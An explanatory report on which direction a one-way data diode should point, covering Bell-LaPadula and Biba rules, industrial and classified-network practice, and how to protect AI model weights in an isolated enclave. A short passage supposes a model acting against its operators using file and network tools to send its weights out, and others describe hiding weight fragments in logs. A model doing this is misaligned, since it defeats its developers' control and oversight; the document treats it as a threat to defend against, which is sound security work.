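# Which Way a One-Way Network Link Should Point: Confidentiality, Integrity and the Protection of AI Model Weights

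## What a one-way link guarantees, and why its direction matters

A one-way network link connects two computer networks and carries data in only one direction, which is set by hardware rather than software. Power plants and other industrial sites use these links to send measurements out to their office networks while keeping attackers away from the machinery. Military and intelligence agencies use them in the opposite direction, to bring outside material into a classified network while keeping secrets in. The equipment can be identical in both cases, but almost everything the link guarantees depends on which way it points.

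Developers of advanced AI now face the same choice. A trained model consists largely of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, and whoever copies them can run the model. The term weight enclave comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a draft standard, and means an isolated network that holds the weights and the machines that must read them directly, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. New code has to get into the enclave and the model's answers have to get out, so developers must decide what kind of link to allow.

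In the rest of this report, the protected network is the one whose secrets or correct operation the link guards, and the outside network is everything on the other side. An inward link carries data only into the protected network, and an outward link carries data only out of it.

### A data diode made from two converters

A data diode is a hardware device that passes data in only one direction. Some commercial models cost more than $100,000, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70. Its main parts are two media converters, small boxes that translate between copper network cable and optical fibre. Each has a transmit port, which emits light, and a receive port, which detects it. Normally two fibres join a pair of converters, one for each direction. Story and den Besten ran fibre only from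 the sender's transmit port towards the receiver's receive port, and covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape, so the receiving converter cannot send light back.

Ethernet devices negotiate the settings of a connection before they use it, and a sender whose receive port receives no light fails at this step and transmits nothing. The build therefore includes an optical splitter, which divides the sender's light between two fibres. One fibre goes to the receiver, and the other loops back to the sender's own receive port, so that the sending converter detects its own light and brings the link up.

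The computers at each end also need adjusting. Most network traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and no acknowledgement can travel back across a diode. The sender has to use UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without waiting for a reply. A lost packet can't be recovered unless the sender included spare data. The sender also can't find the receiver's hardware address in the usual way, by broadcasting a request, because the reply would never come back, so Story and den Besten entered the address by hand.

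Commercial products hide all this behind a computer on each side of the diode. Each computer imitates a two-way partner for the systems on its own network. A data diode with such computers attached is called a unidirectional gateway. *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity* (Ahmed, 2023) treats the two names as synonyms, but the distinction matters because only the diode enforces the direction, while the computers run ordinary software with ordinary flaws.

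Ahmed traces the physical guarantee to two conditions from a 1999 report by Australia's defence research organisation. No fibre may run from the receiving side's transmit port to the sending side's receive port, and the sender's transmitter must be able only to emit light, not detect it. An inspector can check the first condition by following the cables. The second means that if light did travel backwards along the permitted fibre, the transmitter could not turn it into data.

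A firewall rule that blocks traffic in one direction gives a much weaker guarantee than a diode. A firewall's hardware can pass data both ways, and its software discards some of it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can rewrite the rules, which is why Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a diode. An administrator can also rewrite them by mistake. Even a rule that works perfectly seldom makes traffic one-way. "Outbound only" usually restricts who may open a connection, but replies still flow back because TCP cannot work without them. With a diode, an attacker who takes over the computers on both sides still cannot send data back through the fibre. Story and den Besten think that AI may expose more organisations to attacks that defeat software defences, by speeding up the discovery of software flaws that have no patch yet.

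The guarantee covers only one cable, though. In the experiment, the two test computers were also connected by an ordinary Ethernet cable, used to automate the measurements, and both were on the campus network. That does no harm in a laboratory, but in a real installation either connection would make the diode pointless. A reverse channel is any means by which information crosses a one-way link, or the equipment around it, against the permitted direction, and a forgotten cable is the clearest example. Engineers call the evidence and argument that a security device does what its makers claim "assurance". Anyone who looks at a taped port gets some assurance about that port, but none about the computer's other connections.

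### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Which way a one-way link should point depends on what it is meant to protect. Confidentiality means that information does not reach those who should not have it. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) calls a failure of confidentiality a compromise, meaning access to information by someone who lacks the clearance or has no need to know. The report was the first in an influential series written at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force.

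Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems, or gives them commands, without the right to do so. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) describes a failure of integrity as sabotage. By its definition, a system has integrity if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is any good. Availability means that data and systems work when their users need them.

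A thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality, even if the file stays unchanged. An intruder who changes the weights, or the program that loads them, breaks integrity, even if they learn nothing. Someone who crashes the machines that run the model breaks availability.

Office systems generally put confidentiality first, as Ahmed observes, while operators of industrial equipment tend to care more about availability and integrity, because their data are mostly raw readings that are not very secret and a wrong command can injure someone. A single file can also need little confidentiality but high integrity. Biba gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so almost everyone should be able to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so almost no one should be able to change it. Biba added a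 separate scale for integrity because a single label from "public" to "secret" cannot express both requirements.

### The rules of the two models

The model that Bell and LaPadula developed deals with subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, which are files and other containers of information. Every subject and object has a security level, made up of a classification such as Secret and a set of need-to-know categories. A level is at or above another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. (Two levels with different categories can therefore be incomparable, with neither above the other.) Biba restates the model in two lines. Writing sl(x) for the security level of x, s for a subject and o for an object:

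- s observes o ⇒ sl(o) ≤ sl(s)
- s modifies o ⇒ sl(s) ≤ sl(o)

In words: read only at or below your own level, and write only at or above it.

The writing rule, known as the star property, stops a program that is allowed to read a secret from copying it into a file with a lower label. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, quotes the original motive: the model protects "information containers rather than … the information itself", so a malicious program could expose the information by moving it to another container. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, explains that after such copying, the labels in the system's records no longer match what the files contain, and the system cannot control who reads what.

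Bell's version of the writing rule distinguishes between appending to an object, which means adding to it without seeing its contents, and writing to it, which means both altering and seeing it. A program may append to anything at or above its current level, but it may write only to objects at exactly that level, because it is also reading them. An ordinary network connection resembles write access, since each side both sends and receives, so by the same reasoning it is acceptable only between networks of equal level. A data diode reduces the connection to an append, because the sender adds data to the other side and sees nothing in return. This is the most that the model allows between networks of unequal level.

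Biba considers several policies for integrity. The one that became known as the Biba model is the strict integrity policy, which turns both inequalities round. With il(x) for the integrity level of x:

- s observes o ⇒ il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s)

Biba's rules let a program read only at or above its own integrity level and write only at or below it. The writing rule stops an untrustworthy program from altering something important. The reading rule is less intuitive. It prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trustworthy program calls a doctored subroutine or relies on doctored data and then does the damage itself, with all its own privileges. Biba compares the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poison in somebody's food.

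Both sets of rules govern single acts of reading and writing, whereas a network link allows information to pass through many programs and files. Biba closes the gap with a short proof. Suppose a subject s₁ reads object o₁ and modifies object o₂. The reading rule gives il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁), the writing rule gives il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁), and together they give

il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁).

The next subject along the path adds another such step, and since ≤ is transitive, information can never end up in a place of higher integrity than the one it started from. The same argument with the Bell-LaPadula rules gives sl(o₁) ≤ sl(s₁) ≤ sl(o₂), so there information can never end up in a place of lower secrecy. If one treats a whole network as having a single level on each scale, the rules for a link from network X to network Y become very short:

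- Bell-LaPadula permits X → Y only if sl(X) ≤ sl(Y).
- Strict Biba permits X → Y only if il(Y) ≤ il(X).

### A network that ranks high on both scales

Suppose a protected network P holds valuable secrets and its correct operation matters a great deal, while an outside network O ranks low on both counts. Then sl(O) < sl(P) and il(O) < il(P).

An inward link carries data from O to P. Bell-LaPadula allows it because sl(O) ≤ sl(P), but strict Biba forbids it because it requires il(P) ≤ il(O), which is false. An outward link carries data from P to O. Bell-LaPadula forbids this link because it requires sl(P) ≤ sl(O), which is false, while strict Biba allows it because il(O) ≤ il(P). Enforcing both models strictly therefore rules out a link in either direction.

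This result is already implicit in Biba's report, which includes a chart of the kinds of access that remain when both sets of rules apply. Two opposite corners of the chart are empty because a subject that ranks above an object on both scales, or below it on both, can neither read nor modify the object.

Ray (2018), in lecture notes for a computer security course, says that if an organisation uses one label for both confidentiality and integrity, information cannot flow between different classes at all. Ray's remedy is to use independent labels. This helps where the two rankings differ, but not for P and O, whose labels are already independent and rank them in the same order.

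In a set of slides, the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu merges the two models into one diagram. Information enters at the bottom, where secrecy is low and integrity high, and flows up to the top, where secrecy is high and integrity low. P and O sit side by side in the middle, with no path from either to the other. Public but trustworthy material, such as a software release that competent people have reviewed, belongs at the bottom and may flow into P without breaking either rule. But most of what O offers has not been reviewed, and under strict Biba no ordinary program may raise its integrity level; a reviewer needs special permission to do so.

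Many users of one-way links do not face this conflict. If the readings from a power plant are no more secret than the office network that receives them, then sl(P) = sl(O), and an outward link satisfies both models. If an archive of secret documents has no stricter integrity requirement than its sources, then il(P) = il(O), and an inward link satisfies both. The conflict arises when the protected network has stricter requirements for both confidentiality and integrity. A weight enclave looks like such a network, because theft and secret alteration of a model are both serious.

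Any such network with a connection therefore depends on an exception to one of the rules, and its operators need to be able to justify that exception. The early reports contain precedents. Bell noticed that the original star property treated every program as untrustworthy, and revised it to exempt trusted subjects, provided they are first shown not to leak in the way the rule exists to prevent. Biba describes a ring policy, looser than the strict policy, which lets a program read data of any integrity but makes the program responsible for checking them. The ring policy still prevents direct sabotage, but protection against sabotage through poisoned data depends on how good the checks are. Biba therefore recommends the strict policy, while accepting that some environments will find it too cumbersome.

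Biba also considers a low-water mark policy, which lets a program read any data but lowers its integrity level to that of any low-integrity data it reads. This policy works badly in practice because levels only ever fall, and a program can recover only by starting afresh. Still, it seems a roughly accurate description of an unchecked inward link, because once a program has used an unreviewed file that arrived over the link, the operators of P can no longer claim that the program has the integrity it had before.

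*A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000) describes a later combination designed to avoid several of the Biba model's drawbacks. But no model can keep both strict rules and connect P to O, because the inequalities rule it out. Designers must still choose which rule to relax and what to put in its place. For an inward link, the usual substitute is a content filter, which inspects data at the boundary and passes only what meets stated rules. For an outward link, it might be a filter that looks for secrets, or an outbound cap, which is a hardware limit on how much data can leave in a given time.

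The table sets out the position before any such addition, for a plain one-way link with no other connection between the networks.

| Direction | Model it obeys | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward link (O to P) | Bell-LaPadula | Confidentiality of P: nothing leaves through the link | Integrity and availability of P: harmful data can come in | A thief who needs the link to carry secrets out |
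| Outward link (P to O) | Strict Biba | Integrity and availability of P against anything sent from O | Confidentiality of P: secrets can leave | A saboteur in O who needs the link to carry data or commands in |

Ahmed describes the same guarantees by saying that the receiving side of the diode keeps its confidentiality and the sending side keeps its integrity and availability. Availability here means only that outsiders can't disrupt P through an outward link. The link doesn't protect P from a power cut or physical tampering.

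The two guarantees are also less alike than they look in the table. With an inward link, confidentiality holds even if an attacker has taken over every machine in P, because none of them can send data out through the diode. An outward link keeps O from corrupting P, but it does not protect P's integrity from a malicious program that was there from the start or that somebody carried in on a USB stick. Such a program can also use the link to send secrets out. Biba assumes that the protected system behaved properly initially and leaves faults inside it to program verification. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on the Biba model, explains the difference by noting that a program must read a secret before leaking it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Controlling who reads what is therefore enough to contain a secret, whereas integrity always requires some trust in the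 programs that do the writing.

### Why "high side" is a poor guide to direction

People who work with one-way links often call one network the high side and the other the low side, and describe a link as low-to-high or high-to-low. On classified networks, "high" means more secret. A low-to-high diode there is an inward link, which is the safe arrangement because secrets cannot pass through the link to the low side.

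In the nuclear industry, "high" instead refers to the systems whose failure or misuse would be most dangerous. Ahmed cites guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which data may flow only from systems at the highest security level to those at lower levels, with hardware enforcing the direction. An intelligence officer would call a high-to-low flow a leak, but here it is an outward link and again the safe arrangement, because attacks cannot travel through it from the lower levels to the highest.

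The confusion is old. Biba took the names of his integrity classes, Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, from the secrecy scale and redefined them by the harm that unauthorised modification would cause. The same three words were then used for rules that allowed flows in opposite directions, depending on which scale the speaker meant. An engineer who orders a "high-to-low diode" for a weight enclave could be asking for either protection, and a supplier used to the other scale could install the link backwards in good faith. "Inward" and "outward" depend only on which network is being protected, so they mean the same thing in a power station as in an intelligence agency.

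## Outward links: the case for keeping attacks out first

Industrial operators usually choose outward links because they fear a false command far more than a leaked reading.

### Why a false command matters more than a leaked reading

An electricity company runs its substations through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, a network that collects measurements from equipment and sends commands to it. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) explains that many of these systems are decades old and that their designers relied on isolation and obscurity for security. The small computers that operate the equipment in a substation typically share one cable and cannot check who sent a command. An attacker who takes over one of them can impersonate the control centre and tell another to open a circuit breaker. Researchers have repeatedly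 demonstrated this weakness by using off-the-shelf software to intercept messages and insert false ones. In a few cases, the breaker reported that it had opened, but the control centre's computer did nothing because it had never given the order.

Most of these old devices are too weak to run modern cryptography, and power companies will need decades to replace them, so the protection has to come from something added around them. The companies also want to combine their grid data with data from household smart meters and public electric car chargers, which are much easier for strangers to reach. An outward link lets them do this without giving anyone on those newer systems a way to send commands to a substation.

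Ahmed observed that the readings are rarely worth hiding. People who live downstream of a dam need to know how much water is coming, and the same figure feeds the system that controls the floodgates. The operator can publish the number but can't let outsiders change it.

Some plants have secrets, such as a proprietary formula. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, suggests an inward link where these matter most, but considers an outward link better suited to industrial networks in general. One reason is that control equipment has to finish each cycle of measurement and response within a fixed period, so outside traffic can disrupt it even if the traffic contains no commands.

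### Copying a plant's database to the office

Suppose a power station stores its temperatures, pressures and flow rates in a process database on the control network. Engineers at head office want these figures to plan maintenance and spot faults. If they query the plant's database directly, every query is a message into the control network. With an outward link, they query a copy instead. In the kind of gateway that Chan and Zhou describe, an update reaches the copy like this:

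1. The plant's database server opens an ordinary two-way connection to a computer on the plant side of the gateway. A program there, called a proxy, imitates the office database. It answers the server's greeting and acknowledges each message.
2. The proxy passes the readings to a second program, the protocol breaker, which repackages them for one-way travel. It adds error-correcting data, so that the other side can rebuild damaged or missing packets, and it may also encrypt them.
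3. The diode carries the packets across.
4. A computer on the office side unpacks the readings, opens its own two-way connection to the office database and writes them there.
5. The office database sends back an acknowledgement. This gets as far as the office-side computer and stops, because the diode gives it no way to continue.

Suppose an attacker controls the whole office network, including the computer on that side of the gateway. They can read every measurement, falsify the copy and mislead the engineers who use it. But they can't query the real database, scan the control network for weaknesses or flood it with traffic, because none of their packets can cross.

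The drawback is that the plant gets no confirmation over the link that its data arrived. If the link loses more packets than the error correction can repair, the office copy has a gap, and somebody has to notice it and phone the plant. Chan and Zhou expect people to pass on any change the office's analysis suggests, so an engineer calls the control room and an operator there decides what to do. The link also blocks legitimate commands along with false ones, so a manager at head office can't use it to send an emergency stop, and the plant needs a separate and reliable way to trigger one.

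Chan and Zhou consider this too restrictive for some parts of a modern grid, which need data to flow both ways. They are also wary of proposals to add a return channel to a data diode, because it is highly uncertain whether the diode would keep its advantages over a firewall. They instead propose leaving out the diode, assuming that an attacker already controls some devices, and installing one trusted computer in each substation. It monitors the shared cable and also receives an authenticated copy of every genuine command over a separate, secure channel. If it detects a command that matches no copy, it acts to cancel the command's effect. So outward links don't suit a system that needs constant instructions from outside, even in the industry where the case for them is strongest.

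### What the regulators and standards bodies ask for

Nuclear regulators have worked out the idea in some detail. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a reactor operator can meet the NRC's cybersecurity regulation. It is the public draft of Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC issued the final revision in February 2023.

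The draft's example of an acceptable design has five nested security levels. Level 4, the most secure, contains the equipment for safety and security functions and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Data may flow only outward across the two inner boundaries, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, preferably through hardware with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure side. The draft also says that operators should refuse communication started from a lower level unless they have justified a specific exception. Such exceptions are hard to reconcile with a strictly one-way flow, and perhaps the rule is meant for the outer boundaries, where a firewall may be enough.

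The NRC guide sets out one method that the agency's staff will accept, and an operator may use a different one if it can justify the choice. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, a page by a company that sells diodes, overstates the guide's force by describing it as a mandate for isolation. The binding regulation requires layered protection against cyberattacks, and the outward link is one way to provide part of it.

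Revision 1 still seems to be the current edition, but the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), a list released in June, includes a draft of Revision 2. The draft accompanies a proposed rule, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would replace many detailed physical security and cybersecurity requirements with criteria based on performance and risk. Public comments closed on 27 July. On 28 October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order, so the security rule was apparently still pending.

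For industry more broadly, the main American reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), Special Publication 800-82 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This third revision replaced the 2015 edition. "Operational technology" means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. According to OPSWAT, the guide recommends unidirectional gateways for sending data from a high-security plant network to a less secure office network. Coleman, an executive at Owl Cyber Defense, which also sells diodes, says the guide presents these gateways as one part of a layered defence. Both companies have a product to promote, but these two points agree with the NRC's position.

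### What still gets into the plant

The NRC's draft recommends a data diode but says that one alone does not provide adequate protection. An attacker can get round it by supplying equipment or software that is already compromised, or by using portable media, laptops, a wireless connection or physical access to the site. Disconnecting a system altogether doesn't solve the problem either, because a technician can still plug an infected memory stick or diagnostic computer into it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, is the best-known attack on a system of this kind.

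Some of these routes have to stay open because software needs updates, and an update can't come in through an outward link. The NRC therefore accepts updates by other routes if the operator uses several different security measures to ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way. A new virus would still pass the malware check, and the check for alterations would not catch bad code that the supplier had been tricked into shipping.

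Plants also have practical controls on people and portable devices. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a page from the NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body, says that plants approve a portable device for one specific task, scan it for viruses and limit its movement from less secure to more secure equipment. Staff who work on digital plant equipment undergo extra security screening. The NRC's draft adds an inspection in which someone traces every connection from each critical device to its end, which would catch the forgotten cable described earlier.

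The NEI concludes that nuclear plants are well protected against attacks like Stuxnet. As an industry body it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a plant whose software seldom changes, because engineers have time to examine and test each update before installation.

### The case for treating an AI cluster like a power station

Someone convinced by the industrial practice could argue for the same arrangement around an AI cluster, the group of machines that trains or runs a model, first as a defense against theft. A remote intruder rarely knows in advance where the weights are or which accounts can read them. They break into one machine, explore to work out where to go next, and copy the files only at the end. Each step depends on what they found in the previous one, so they have to keep sending new instructions. If nothing can enter the cluster, they can't send any.

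Scott says that most attacks rely on two-way traffic. Similarly, the GCSB, a New Zealand intelligence agency, says in its security manual for government that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to extract information.

An outward link also protects against tampering. A remote intruder who can't send anything in can't alter the training data, replace the training program or switch off the monitoring software. An inward link offers no such protection. An outward link therefore appears to guard both the weights and the training process, with a barrier that doesn't depend on bug-free software. That barrier becomes more valuable if AI makes software flaws easier to find, as Story and den Besten expect.

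This is a serious argument, and it holds for an intruder who starts outside the cluster and has no other way in. How widely it applies depends on how many of the people and programs that might steal a model fit that description.

### What a cluster has to let in

A power station's fuel arrives through a gate, but an AI cluster runs on data, which have to get in somehow.

The volume of data is not much of an obstacle, at least for text. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), at about four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Video takes up far more space, but a van full of drives can deliver a lot of it. Code is a harder problem because researchers change their programs all the time, often in response to the last experiment, and depend on outside software that also changes. Carrying each change in by hand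 and inspecting it as a nuclear plant inspects an update would slow the work enormously.

A cluster that serves customers can't work behind an outward link, because every question to the model is a message going in. The arrangement could suit only a cluster used for training or for research by people on the site.

Even there, the drives are an inbound route. The NRC's two conditions for updates offer limited protection, since a virus scanner is not designed to detect a document written to teach the model bad behaviour. After closing the network route into the cluster, the developer would still bring in more material by other routes than any power station does.

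If the developer replaces the drives with a second link that points inward, an intruder can send commands through one link and collect the results through the other. The GCSB's observation still partly applies, because using two separate paths takes more work than using one. But the original argument was that no command could enter, and that is no longer true.

### Why blocking commands does not block theft

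The argument about theft also assumes that the thief needs to give instructions from outside. Some thieves don't, because they already have a program or an accomplice inside.

A planted program can carry its instructions with it. It might arrive in a software library, wait until it finds very large files in a format used for model weights, and start sending them out. An employee with access to the weights can do the same by hand. A model acting against its operators' wishes could also do it, if it has tools that can read files and send data. An AI cluster would also be unusually useful to a planted program that does need to improvise, since the models there can write code and plan.

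In all of these cases, the weights can leave through the outward link at its full speed. Scott built a diode from $110 of parts rated at up to 100 megabits per second. At that rate, one terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to cross. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which would be a more natural choice for a large cluster, would carry them in under 14 minutes. The sender gets no confirmation that the files arrived, but error correction handles most losses, and a thief with enough time can send everything twice.

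The thief also has to collect the data on the other side. Scott notes that many commercial gateways deliver their traffic to a single fixed destination, so the thief would need control of that machine or of something it passes data to. This is of little concern in a power station, where the design is meant to keep the plant safe even if an attacker takes over the office network, and the attacker would gain only temperature readings. An AI developer who copies the design also copies the assumption that the outside network may already be compromised, but an attacker there would gain whatever the cluster sends.

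Scott describes data diodes as an effective defence against exfiltration, the covert removal of data from a network. That is true of an inward link, but relying on an outward link to prevent exfiltration would be dangerous because it allows data to leave.

The outward link still makes theft harder, because a planted program has to work without outside help, and an outsider who could otherwise have controlled the attack remotely has to find an accomplice or compromise a supplier. A well-funded intelligence service might manage either. The consequences of choosing the wrong direction also differ from those in a power station. A developer who discovers in time that someone tampered with a training run can often go back to an earlier saved copy, but has no way to recall stolen weights.

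### Where an outward link still makes sense

The best use for an outward link in an AI cluster is probably to send logs, the running records of what each machine does, to a separate monitoring network. An intruder who takes over a machine will often try to delete the evidence. If the machine has already sent its records through a one-way link, the intruder can't look for the copies, because nothing comes back to show where they are. The link also keeps attacks out of the cluster, as it would for a plant. Someone who breaks into the monitoring network, perhaps by sending its staff an infected email, can't use it to reach the cluster. OPSWAT promotes outward links for the same purpose in military settings, where remote sites send logs and equipment readings to a central monitoring system that can't send commands back.

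An outward link can expose sensitive information even in routine records. Ordinary logs contain account names, software versions and machine names, which together would help an attacker find a way through the network. Training records include the settings and results of each run, which competitors would like to have. If the logs include users' questions and the model's answers, they may contain private information. A crash report can include a copy of part of a machine's memory, and if that machine has the weights loaded, the copy may contain some of them. A planted program could also cut the weights into small pieces and write them into the logs.

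The developer therefore has to give the monitoring network the same secrecy level as the cluster. The outward link then satisfies both Bell-LaPadula and strict Biba, as long as the monitoring network's integrity level is no higher than the cluster's. The link protects the cluster from the monitoring network, but some other barrier has to keep the secrets of both from the outside world. If the logs must go to a less secret network, the developer needs to limit their content and the speed of the link, and should assume some information will leak anyway.

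Two practical problems remain. The link points into the monitoring network, so an intruder in the cluster can send malformed records through it to crash or take over the software that reads them. The monitoring staff also can't use the link to stop anything alarming they see, so they need another way to shut the cluster down, even if that is only a telephone and someone on site with the authority to cut the power.

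Outward links also suit the pumps, chillers and backup generators of a large data centre, which are the kind of industrial equipment the practice was developed for. A false command could overheat the computers, while the outgoing readings are mostly harmless. An observer might be able to tell from changes in power use and cooling when a large training run starts and stops, but no weights can leave this way, provided that the network controlling the equipment has no connection to the network that holds the model.

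## Inward links: the case for keeping secrets in first

Governments usually connect their classified networks the other way round, with links that let data in and nothing out, because disclosure is harder to undo than damage. An agency can repair a computer that an attacker has crashed and restore a corrupted file from a backup, but it cannot make an informant's name secret again once a foreign intelligence service has read it.

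Governments use cross-domain solutions to exchange information between networks with different levels of trust. According to *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025), a guide from Waterfall Security, which sells unidirectional gateways, the top priority for this equipment is almost always to prevent data theft, and keeping malware out comes second.

Supporters of inward links plan for an attacker who already controls computers on both sides of the link. Intelligence services collect software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and these can stay useful for years. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites earlier work in which a median of five years passed between an attacker discovering a flaw and an outsider discovering it. A firewall with an undiscovered flaw may let secrets out, but an inward diode has no hardware for sending data out. Waterfall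 Security concludes that stolen passwords and unknown flaws don't matter if the defences physically cannot leak. This is true of the diode, but someone could still carry secrets out on a memory stick.

The Bell-LaPadula rules permit this inward flow, and some governments regulate the equipment used for it. New Zealand's GCSB, for example, requires the country's agencies to use specified kinds of device for one-way gateways between networks of different classification.

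### Bringing internet research into a secret network

The German company secunet sells a one-way gateway for networks classified up to SECRET and NATO SECRET. Its listed uses include moving the results of internet research from an unclassified network into a SECRET one. Suppose an analyst on the SECRET network is studying a foreign port while a colleague with an ordinary internet connection collects news reports about it.

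The colleague saves the reports to a transfer computer on the unclassified network. Only authorised users or programs may start a transfer, and the gateway logs each one. The computer sends the files and error-correction data through the diode at up to one gigabit per second. A second transfer computer, inside the SECRET network, repairs any errors and forwards the files to a server, where the analyst opens them. secunet's protocol corrects errors but doesn't report them, so the colleague never learns over the link whether the files arrived.

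The gateway can forward email in the same way, so the analyst can receive messages but can't reply to them or use the link to search the web. The agency may prefer this, because a search reveals what the searcher is interested in. The usual substitute is to copy whole sources inward, so that analysts can search them freely without their queries leaving the network. Customers of secunet can mirror busy web and database servers inside the more secret network, much as a power station copies its process database to head office.

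Suppose one of the news reports contains malware. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists, among the main threats to connected networks, an attacker who sends in malicious software to leak data back along the return path. With this gateway, the malware may get in, take over the analyst's computer, read everything on it and delete files, but the link has no return path for leaking the data.

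People have traditionally brought files into isolated networks on memory sticks. A stick usually comes out again, and malware can load it with secrets while it is inside. An inward link that replaces regular use of memory sticks can therefore be safer for confidentiality than having no network connection at all.

### "Protecting secrets" and "protecting assets"

Diode vendors distinguish between two uses of their product. Nexor's *Protecting Confidential information Using Data Diodes* calls them "protecting secrets", where confidentiality comes first, and "protecting assets", where integrity does, typically in industrial installations. *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016), from NCC Group, another diode vendor, makes the same distinction. It counts the intellectual property of private companies among the secrets, with pharmaceuticals, finance and other expensive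 research as examples, and includes power grids, waterworks and blast furnaces among the assets.

An AI developer could easily misread these labels. In ordinary business terms a trained model is an asset, perhaps the company's most valuable. But if the main fear is that somebody will copy the model, the vendors would class it as a secret. A developer who asks for a diode to "protect our AI assets" might therefore be offered the industrial arrangement, with the link pointing outward. In 2016 NCC Group identified industrial control as the largest private-sector use of diodes, so suppliers to private companies may well have had more practice with that direction.

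NCC Group also says, correctly, that a single diode could serve both purposes, but the two benefits go to different networks. In one of Waterfall Security's examples, a country sends passport records from its airports and seaports to a central archive, with gateways at both ends that all point towards the archive. The gateways at the ports keep attacks out of the ports' equipment, and the gateway at the archive keeps travellers' details from leaking back out. A weight enclave needs both protections, and no single link can give both to the same network.

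### Why model weights resemble a state secret

The practice of treating weights primarily as a secret owes much to a 2024 RAND study. RAND limited the study to the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of the most advanced models. It acknowledged that integrity and availability also matter, but left them out.

In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the study, explained the choice. The weights bring together everything that is expensive about making a model, including the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Nevo cited estimates that the computing cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs and can run the model for a tiny fraction of them.

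The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer can watch how customers use a model and block dangerous requests, but can't do either with a copy on somebody else's computers. Training the model to refuse such requests doesn't help much, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. And the developer can't get the copy back. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked for good. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

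Rodriguez raised the objection that newer models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo accepted that this matters for economic competition between countries, although a theft might still save the thief years of work. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. This seems right for a dangerous model, but if a model's value is mainly commercial, the loss shrinks with time, and a developer might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for convenience.

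Nevo also gave a reason not to rely on the honesty of employees. If fifty people can read the weights and the developer is 98% confident that each won't steal them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, assuming their decisions are independent. If an inward link is the enclave's only connection, a dishonest employee can't send the files out over the network and would have to carry them past the guards on a drive.

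The size of the weights makes this kind of barrier more useful. A terabyte of weights fits on a single drive, but nobody can memorise it or copy it out by hand. RAND contrasts this with a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere.

The same fact weakens the case for a link that lets nothing out. An informant's name is only a few bytes, so even a tiny leak can reveal it, while a thief needs a large share of a model's weights for them to be of much use. RAND's strictest recommendations therefore allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network that holds weights. RAND supplied the main argument for putting confidentiality first, but it didn't propose a receive-only enclave.

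### What RAND has added since 2024

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. RAND points out that these are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An inward link could keep the code and documents from leaving over the network, but it could not stop an engineer from taking what they remember to a competitor.

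RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, aims for integrity as well as confidentiality. It proposes purpose-built centres for running trained models, with data diodes and strict separation between their parts, to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from both theft and manipulation. The design is meant to reach Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, at which a system could plausibly defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged this level to be out of reach for the time being, but it now says that developers can build such centres with proven technology.

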